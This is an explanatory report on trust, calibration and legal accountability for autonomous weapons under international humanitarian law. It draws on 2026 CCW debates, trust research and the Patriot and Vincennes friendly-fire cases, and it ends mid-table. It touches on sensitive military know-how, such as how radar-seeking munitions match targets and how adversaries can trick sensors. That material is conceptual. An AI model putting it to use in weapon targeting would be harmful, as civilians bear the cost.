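# Trust in Autonomous Weapons: Calibration, Intelligibility and Accountability under International Humanitarian Law

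## What do the laws of war ask of people who use autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The operator, who activates or supervises the system, and the commander, who plans or orders the attack, decide where it will go, for how long, and what kinds of target it may strike. They do not choose the specific target, and they may not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, they still have duties concerning that target and the civilians near it. They can meet those duties only by relying on the machine to some degree, so when such reliance is justified is a legal question as well as a psychological and technical one.

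Weapons of this kind have existed for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. It runs the whole sequence from search to firing without operator input (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood count anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines under what they call the standard definition, which the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) share. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) nonetheless describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, presumably referring to newer systems, such as those that recognise vehicles or people in images. It adds that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

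### The 2026 characterisation

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty framework that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. On 4 September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing a shared description of these weapons. Paragraph 25, quoted in Sari's EJIL:Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group calls this a working characterisation, not a legal definition, and has left it open to revision.

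States and lawyers still disagree about several of its terms. The broadest is "capable". India had wanted "designed to", but according to a United Nations transcript, the Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record before the adoption that only what a system can do matters, not its purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood find the result far too broad, because an interceptor meant solely to destroy objects can also kill people if debris falls on a town.

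In the 31 August debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Panama objected to the text's focus on lethality because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. It asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that causes a civilian to lose a limb. Australia answered that the paragraph, read as a whole, would still cover a lethal system used in a non-lethal way. Czechia worried instead that the text would be too broad and cover air defences that must react within seconds.

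The phrase "operating together" is also new. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". In den Bosch said the simpler words carry the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. The older wording excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery could fire without the data. Under the newer wording, a network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires may count as an autonomous weapon in one combination today and in another tomorrow. Its parts might then need legal review, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be unlawful before using it.

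The most important dispute for trust concerns weapons whose targets a person has already chosen. A system falls within the characterisation when people have set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics, for instance "hostile air-defence radars". It falls outside when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". A missile that a gunner locks on to one tank before launch is therefore outside. Bangladesh feared that "specific group of targets" would let a system pick individual targets inside a broad category, and it preferred "group of specific targets", as did the ICRC. In den Bosch kept his wording and explained that it means a grouping the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the system chooses.

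A munition sent against a particular column of tanks still has to distinguish the tanks from an ambulance that has joined them, and whoever sent it is relying on its sensors to do so. Ireland also pointed out that the longer a system operates, the more out of date the operator's assessment of the target becomes. In den Bosch responded by adding the moment of engagement to the draft.

None of this is treaty law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and that its references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing IHL. The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 then ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Commanders today are bound by the general law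 of targeting.

### Weapons that choose and software that advises

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or attacks to a person, who then decides. US forces use one such system, the Maven Smart System, to sift sensor data and put possible targets before an analyst. The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon, a munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. US usage also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which a bill in the U.S. Congress defines as one meant to engage only targets that a human operator has already selected, even if the weapon finds, tracks and points them out by itself.

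The boundary is less firm in practice. Australia told the Geneva group that the characterisation was not meant to capture decision-support systems that feed information to an autonomous weapon, but on Sari's reading, the phrase "operating together" might include them. A single installation can also cross the boundary when its crew switches it from requiring approval for each shot to firing unless someone intervenes.

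Much of the evidence on how people rely on military machines concerns decision support. It bears on autonomous weapons because users of both must judge whether a machine's classification is good enough to act on. An analyst using decision support sees each recommendation and can refuse it, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon accepts in advance a series of classifications that he or she may never see. If people follow bad recommendations even with contrary evidence on the screen, there is little reason to expect better judgement from operators who cannot see that evidence. Remedies transfer less well, because a display that helps an analyst catch individual errors does not help an operator who made his or her last decision an hour before the strike.

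### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The central rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The first rule is distinction, set out in Article 48, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

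Those last words matter a great deal for a weapon that may strike hours after launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts a military radar, which is a military objective by nature, with a civilian bus that carried soldiers and has gone back to carrying passengers. The bus is no longer a lawful target because its use has changed, but its shape is the same. For this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It would also completely ban autonomous weapons that target people.

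Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, found that lawyers disagree about what "specific" means for a weapon that works from a stored target profile. Some think a class of targets is specific enough, while others require one identified target. If the stricter reading is right, the law already prohibits much of what makes autonomous weapons useful.

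Proportionality applies once the target itself is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects, or some combination of these, excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no formula for weighing the expected harm against the anticipated advantage. Because both are forecasts, an attack that looked excessive when the commander ordered it is unlawful even if civilians escape harm, and a high civilian toll does not by itself prove a breach.

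Article 57 sets out the precautions that attackers must take to comply with the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and are not specially protected. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack that they should expect to be disproportionate. If several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. Even after launch, attackers must call off the attack or suspend it once it is clear that they have the wrong kind of target or that the civilian harm would be excessive. States commonly interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

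The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, but they are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind states generally because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. The ICRC's study of custom includes all three rules. Bruun and colleagues cite its Rules 1 and 7 for the core of distinction, 11 to 13 for indiscriminate attacks, 14 for proportionality and 15 to 19 for precautions. The substance of these rules therefore binds non-parties, though not necessarily in the Protocol's exact words. The study is the ICRC's account of state practice, and states may contest it. In Geneva, Türkiye accepted several paragraphs of the 2026 report that use the word "must", but declined to acknowledge that they state settled custom for countries outside the Protocol.

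### Who owes the duties, and what they must know

All these duties fall on people and states. A munition cannot breach Article 57, and those who launch it cannot transfer their obligations to it. Bruun and colleagues, drawing on states' submissions and a workshop with 27 legal experts, describe this as well established. Russia, which sees no need for new prohibitions, told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties that IHL applies fully to these weapons. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March 2026 that other states see a gap in IHL, which places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. How to respond to a bad strike, whether through a criminal trial, a disciplinary measure or compensation from the state, is a separate question.

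The workshop's participants found no treaty or customary rule that forbids a commander from letting autonomous functions inform or implement parts of a targeting judgement. They also agreed that this reliance must have limits, partly because some rules call for judgements in context that cannot be reduced to technical indicators. The limits remain unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that during the March 2026 session several states pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, while the United States rejected fixed thresholds.

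The law judges attackers by the information available at the time of the attack. According to Sari, the appeals judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, looked at the particular object struck and asked what someone with the facts available then could reasonably have taken it to be. This test protects honest mistakes, but it does not protect ignorance the attacker could have remedied, because the belief must be reasonable and the attacker has a duty to verify the target. If test reports show that a weapon's seeker confuses two types of emitter, a commander who launches it among both without reading the reports should have known about the problem. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that users need at least some understanding of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States disagree about how much users need to know and how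 far ahead of the strike they need to know it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are often confused in everyday speech, but they are distinct here. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Reliance is conduct, which includes accepting, checking or overriding the system's output. An officer under fire may launch a munition he doesn't trust because he has nothing else, while another officer may trust the same munition but not use it because her orders don't allow it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system and its makers that would justify trust in given conditions. A radar seeker may be trustworthy over open sea but not over a busy port.

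Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with what the system can do in the case at hand. Over-trust is more trust than the system's performance in those conditions justifies, and under-trust is less. Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available evidence against it, while complacency means watching less carefully because one expects the machine to be right. IHL has no rule about any of these states of mind as such. An investigator would look at what people did in relying on the system, including what they launched or failed to check. Trust matters because it helps to produce that conduct, and trustworthiness matters because it can make the conduct reasonable.

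Those grounds are of little use to people who cannot understand them. Intelligibility is the umbrella term for how far responsible people can understand what a system will do, where it fails and why it acted. Many modern systems are instead opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. The July 2026 draft of the Geneva report called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability together. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September records In den Bosch acknowledging that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of IHL. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task. The other three concern how well people understand the system, and people need them at different times.

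### A radar-hunting munition before, during and after the attack

Predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects in given conditions, and they need it before the attack. The Harpy is a convenient example because its task is narrow. Sari's post for the Lieber Institute, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), describes how a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy orbits, searches for emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on a match. People have done part of the work beforehand by classing active hostile radars as military objectives, building the library and setting the confidence a match must reach.

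The commander therefore needs to know before launch how the munition will behave over this area on this day. That includes whether an airport's approach radar could produce a match, how jamming affects the comparison, how long the munition will stay in the air, and where it will come down if it finds no target. Distinction is a fairly small problem with this type of target, since a hostile air-defence radar does not become a civilian object the way a bus can. Proportionality is harder, because a mobile radar may be parked beside a clinic and nothing in the sequence Sari describes detects who is near the antenna. The commander has to deal with that in advance by choosing an area and a time in which few civilians could be close to any radar.

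Lawyers disagree about whether such preparation fulfils the legal duty. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, when users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon could make, across its whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. Sari replies that verification applies to the particular object struck. He divides it into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one classified. The last step can only happen after launch, and with the Harpy the munition performs it. He argues that if people had to complete every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and that the ICRC itself does not go that far. The two positions are closer in practice, because both require the commander to have good grounds before launch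 for expecting the weapon to match targets correctly.

Explainability means being able to give reasons for a particular output in terms that a person can use. It matters most during the attack, but only if somebody can act on the reasons. If the munition tells its operator which emitter it has matched, by what signature and with what confidence, an operator who knows that a civilian radar stands at those coordinates can call off the dive, as Article 57 would require. If there is no data link, or the operator has only two seconds to respond, the same explanation changes nothing. Sari sees three ways for designers to handle duties that arise after activation. They can hand control back to a person along with the sensor information, which is slower. They can leave the assessment to the machine, although it is widely agreed that current systems cannot assess proportionality. Or they can program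 the weapon to break off whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle. The Harpy already aborts if the radar stops emitting, but it would not abort because a family was walking past the antenna.

Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what the system and the people around it did. If the munition hits an airport radar, the error may lie in the signature library, a threshold somebody set too low, an area drawn too wide, or jamming no one could have foreseen, and the legal consequences depend on which it was. Investigators will want the emission as the sensor received it, the entry it matched, the version of the library, the settings at launch, and the information about civilian emitters that the commander had or could have obtained. They may also want an explanation of the match, as testers do long before any launch. Investigators will find little of this in the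 wreckage, since the munition destroys itself in the strike. Most of it has to come from data the munition transmitted in flight and records the crew and headquarters kept before launch.

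## How do operators come to trust or distrust a weapon?

A crew about to launch a radar-hunting munition must decide how far to rely on it, though they may know it only from a manual, some hours in a simulator and what other crews have told them. Psychologists and engineers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly among people using autopilots, factory controllers and car navigation. Their findings are therefore a better guide to how people come to trust machines in general than to what a particular weapon crew will do.

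### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, sorts the information on which people base their trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the crew is using it as intended. For the munition, performance is its record of hits and misses in trials, process is comparing what it detects with its signature library, and purpose is destroying enemy air defences.

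People use one kind of information about a weapon to infer another. A crew that understands the comparison, unlike one that knows only the trial record, can work out that a civilian radar with a similar signal might produce a false match, even if no trial included one. Lee and See also conclude that trust tends to be stable when it has several foundations and volatile when it has only one. A crew that trusts a weapon only for its good record loses that reason at the first bad miss.

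Trust between people often starts with observed behaviour and grows into something like faith, but trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they had any record of its performance to judge. Soldiers are in much the same position when they receive a new weapon with a stated purpose and their own service's approval, so their early trust is largely trust in the people who tested and bought it.

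Operators' trust in a weapon depends only partly on calculation. Lee and See argue that people also judge by category and by feeling, and that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. For example, a crew may trust a new seeker because it has the same name as an old one that worked.

### From the first briefing to the first failure

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) applies Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's model of trust to military units. The model, drawn from their 2015 survey of the research, divides trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust is the general readiness to trust machines that a person brings to the job. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and stress. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system and how they have seen it perform.

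People's disposition to trust varies with culture, age, gender and personality, though Mayer reports few clear tendencies. In one comparison that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. In an experiment from the same review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. A navy would therefore not necessarily get better supervision by choosing sceptical operators. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say the idea needs further work.

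The effect of workload is clearer. People whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, but people who also had other tasks caught fewer. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots, and again with infrequent faults. Weapon crews nearly always have other tasks. In a flight simulation, taking the monitoring back from the machine for ten minutes made people substantially better at spotting its later failures.

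Time pressure can change how operators act without changing how much they trust a system. Mayer warns that operators who must act quickly may not look at a system's confidence level for its output. They may also trust a system but lack the time to engage it. Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control, while those less sure of themselves tend to hand over. A tired and inexperienced operator facing a fast attack may well accept an output they would have questioned in calmer conditions.

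Mayer lists organisational structure and attitudes to authority as influences on trust, and RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that trust in military AI depends on command structures, culture and leadership as well as on the technology. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members base their trust partly on regulatory oversight. But rank can also lead operators to rely on a system without trusting it. If a commander has publicly backed a system, a junior operator may accept outputs despite doubting them, and the log will show the same key press whether or not the operator trusted the output.

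Learned trust starts to form before anyone uses a system, based on its reputation. Lee and See describe research on warnings in which false alarms made people slower to respond. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, so people responded faster even though the warnings had not improved.

Mayer notes that people often expect machines to work perfectly and tend to over-correct when an error occurs, going straight from over-trust to distrust. If a system is unreliable at first, people continue to trust it less even after it improves. They also tend to judge a system by its worst behaviour. The kind of fault matters as much as its size. In the studies Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. A crew can adjust its aim, for example, if a munition always lands ten metres short. The studies also found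 that people went on relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

### Knowing what a weapon will do and knowing why

Most of this research treats the machine as a piece of equipment. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that the trust soldiers place in equipment is not enough for weapons with much autonomy. In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call it "thin" trust, meaning that soldiers know what the equipment will do because it is predictable and reliable. Thin trust works only in familiar conditions. Battle produces situations that training did not cover, so soldiers need "thick" trust in one another. They know why a comrade acts as she does, so they can expect her to act sensibly even when they cannot predict what she will do.

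An autonomous weapon fits neither pattern well. Its military value lies partly in adapting to changing conditions, but the more it adapts, the harder it is for soldiers to predict what it will do. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so they cannot rely on understanding its reasons as they would a comrade's. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

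The argument applies most strongly to the machines Roff and Danks have in mind, which respond to shifts in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. The radar-hunting munition does neither, and predictability may be enough for a crew using it over a well-surveyed area. But even a simple weapon can behave exactly as designed in a place where the design no longer suits the conditions. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says that engineers are good at making systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at making systems that recognise when the context has changed.

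Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, objects that trust has never required seeing how another works. He points out that humans are opaque to one another and trust one another anyway, largely through familiarity. He thinks an opaque weapon can also earn trust if it works as intended across a great many test conditions. He is right that people can come to trust what they cannot see into, but this does not establish that they should trust it in untested conditions. Comrades can guess each other's reasons fairly well because they share training, a language and a human psychology, while nobody has comparable grounds for guessing how a neural network will treat an unfamiliar scene.

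One can also accept much of Roff and Danks's argument without attributing a mind to the weapon. RUSI holds that trust in AI consists of expectations about its behaviour, with no reference to intentions or morality. Danks says in the interview that users need to understand what the system prioritises. For a munition, this could mean knowing whether its designers made it strike or break off when a match is doubtful. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, presents trust as a choice between seeing the weapon as a tool and as a moral agent. Roff and Danks reject both labels in their slides, and a crew that has learned how the weapon behaves in doubtful cases does not need to choose between them.

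Since existing practice gives soldiers little chance to acquire such knowledge, Roff and Danks propose three changes and suggest that all of them may be necessary. A specialist in each unit would work closely with the weapon, the whole unit would train with it, and the military would change how it develops and buys such systems so that everyone understands them and their uses. Mayer describes the specialist as a liaison officer through whom the others acquire their trust, but notes that the others would again be relying on reputation, though from a much better source than gossip. He also repeats Roff and Danks's caution that the training setting matters, since basic training carries low risks and an advanced exercise can simulate a battlefield.

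### Hitting the target and sparing civilians

A crew may trust a weapon to do one thing and not another. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire around this idea, and the HRI Scale Database's entry for the *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists its 16 items. Half concern performance trust, with words such as "reliable", "predictable" and "competent", and half concern moral trust, with terms such as "sincere", "principled" and "has integrity".

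The original MDMT divided performance trust and moral trust into two scales each. In an experiment with 798 participants, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019) found that the answers best fitted two dimensions, with reliable and capable forming one and ethical and sincere the other. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*, have since adopted five scales and say that the measure needs further validation. The evidence is therefore stronger for the broad division between performance and moral trust than for any particular number of scales within it.

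Wood applies the division to weapons. He writes that a system might find enemy vehicles and guide munitions into them very reliably without taking nearby civilians into account. Performance trust in it would be high and deserved. Another system might complete fewer strikes because its designers built it to hold back when it detects a risk to civilians. It would look worse by the number of completed strikes, although proportionality may demand that restraint. Wood adds that the mission also matters, since an army fighting another army may find a highly lethal drone trustworthy while a peacekeeping force may not.

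Wood admits that moral terms are awkward to apply to a machine. Lee and See's account avoids this difficulty because they hold that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. On this view, moral trust in a weapon is trust in the people who decided what it would look for and when it would break off. But crews are more likely to see performance figures, which is dangerous because a hit rate counts a strike on the right tank as a success even if a full bus is passing. An operator can therefore know the hit rate exactly and still over-trust the weapon in a city street.

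### What calibration requires

In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) count trust as calibrated only if it exactly matches a system's performance. That match could hold on average or case by case. Lee and See provide terms for this difference. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust follows changes in capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent and the operator's confidence barely moves, resolution is poor. Trust can also be specific to one function or mode of the system, and to current conditions.

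The average is not enough. Suppose a decision-support system classifies 100 objects as hostile or not hostile and gets 80 right. An operator accepts or rejects each output. The operator decides correctly by accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
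| Operator A | 64 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Operator B | 76 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Operators A and B both accept 80 of 100 outputs, which matches the system's average reliability. A accepts 80 per cent of the right outputs and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. A could have got the same result by ignoring the screen and rejecting one output in five at random. B accepts 95 per cent of the right outputs and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. B makes 24 more correct decisions than A, entirely because B is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

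A's judgement adds nothing, however much worse a wrongful acceptance is than a wrongful rejection. Accepting everything would do less harm than A does if a wrongful acceptance is less than four times as bad, and rejecting everything would do less harm if it is more than four times as bad. At exactly four times, all three policies do equal harm.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the traditional measure, in which accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Operator A did each 16 times, so these terms describe the problem poorly, and advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not address it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too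 often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when its recommendation differs from the person's own:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the machine's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own prior judgement. The formula leaves out cases where the person and the machine agree, because we cannot tell whom the person followed. If all 100 cases in the example are disagreements, A and B have the same reliance level, 80 per cent, and the whole gap between them is discrimination loss. The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often the system is right may need its accuracy figures. Those figures would not help A, whose acceptance rate already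 matches them, but who needs some way to recognise when the system is wrong.

The operator of an autonomous weapon usually cannot accept or reject individual outputs, so must judge when to use the weapon. For example, a seeker might identify its target correctly 95 per cent of the time over open sea and 50 per cent near a busy port. If two thirds of its missions are at sea, its average is again 80 per cent. A commander who knows only the average will trust it equally in both places, too little at sea and far too much near the port. Knowing both figures would allow the commander to use the weapon at sea and keep it away from the port.

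### Rare errors and missing feedback

Operator B's skill is hard to acquire with a good weapon, because good weapons seldom fail. Suppose a weapon misidentifies its target once in 200 engagements, and a crew takes part in 50. The crew has about a 78 per cent chance (0.995^50) of seeing no error, in which case their experience will be the same as with a perfect weapon. A crew that does see an error will have seen at least one in 50, which is at least four times the true error rate. Since people judge systems by their worst behaviour, the two crews may form opposite views of the same weapon, both wrong. Neither will have seen enough errors to learn which conditions cause them.

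Trust and distrust both tend to reinforce themselves. Lee and See point out that operators may check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can continue to grow despite occasional faults. Operators who distrust a system leave it switched off and learn nothing more about it. This problem is worse for autonomous weapons than for decision-support software, because an analyst can watch software mark possible targets without relying on it, but the only way to observe how a weapon carries out attacks is to let it attack or to simulate the attack.

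Even after an engagement, crews often cannot find out whether the weapon identified the target correctly. If they fired, they may never learn what the weapon hit, and if they held fire, they may never learn whether the target was hostile. Spectacular errors, such as the Patriot missile batteries' shooting down of allied aircraft in 2003, affect the weapon's reputation among all crews, but a crew may never learn of its own ordinary mistakes.

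Operators' past experience with a weapon can also stop applying. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, quotes Lindsay's argument that AI depends on large amounts of data and stable collective judgements, both of which are hard to obtain in war. Schraagen infers that drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for wartime. This is too sweeping, since he also reports that Ukraine has used drones in an autonomous attack mode, but operators' trust may still be miscalibrated if a weapon's error rate in war differs from its rate in trials. Danks expects adversaries to work hard to create situations that trick a weapon's sensors, much as a few pieces of tape can make a car's software misread a stop sign. Software updates can also change how a weapon behaves, and Mayer expects forces to update whole swarms with a few keystrokes. After such an update, a crew's experience may no longer match the weapon's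 behaviour.

Exercises can supply some of the missing feedback because instructors know what each object really was and can plant failures for crews to find. But instructors can plant only the failures they know about, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for others.

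## What have over-trust and distrust done in combat?

The best-documented cases come from air defence, where the equipment records much of what the operators could have seen. Investigators review these recordings when a weapon destroys an allied aircraft or an airliner, but crews may never learn of its ordinary mistakes. Accounts of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars are more relevant to current systems, but they are weaker evidence because most depend on anonymous sources or unpublished reviews.

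### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

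The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which should have replied with a code, but got no answer. They then fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

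They could check little else. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working on its own.

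The crew's IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it largely repeated a test that had contributed to the classification. Patriot already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. The crew therefore had almost no contrary evidence to ignore, so the case does not fit automation bias well. They still over-trusted the system, because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.

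If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because Patriot would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board listed this training as a contributing factor, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the routing of aircraft. US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence.

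### Two accounts of the F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 near Karbala as it flew back to its carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The published summary did not explain why a jet had looked like a missile.

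John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a track for a missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

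The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, and on whether the radar misread a real aircraft or displayed a false track. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that a later Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he considers unjustified. In both accounts, the additional people failed to provide an independent check. The operators in Central Command's account treated agreement between similar radars as confirmation, and the tactical director in Hawley's either did not know or had forgotten what the standby switch was holding back.

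Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the information did not reach crew training. The Army also placed inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

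Other official sources support much of this. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that exercises had already shown that Patriot positively identified too few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, which was no surprise after many training exercises. It also criticised the use of a largely automatic operating protocol, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war where nearly everything in the sky was friendly. But it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

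### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airline flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and other data for the crew. The captain made the decision to fire, so Aegis served as decision support. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports.

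| | Crew's report after the engagement | Ship's recorded data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode II, a military mode | Mode III only, which civilian aircraft use |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

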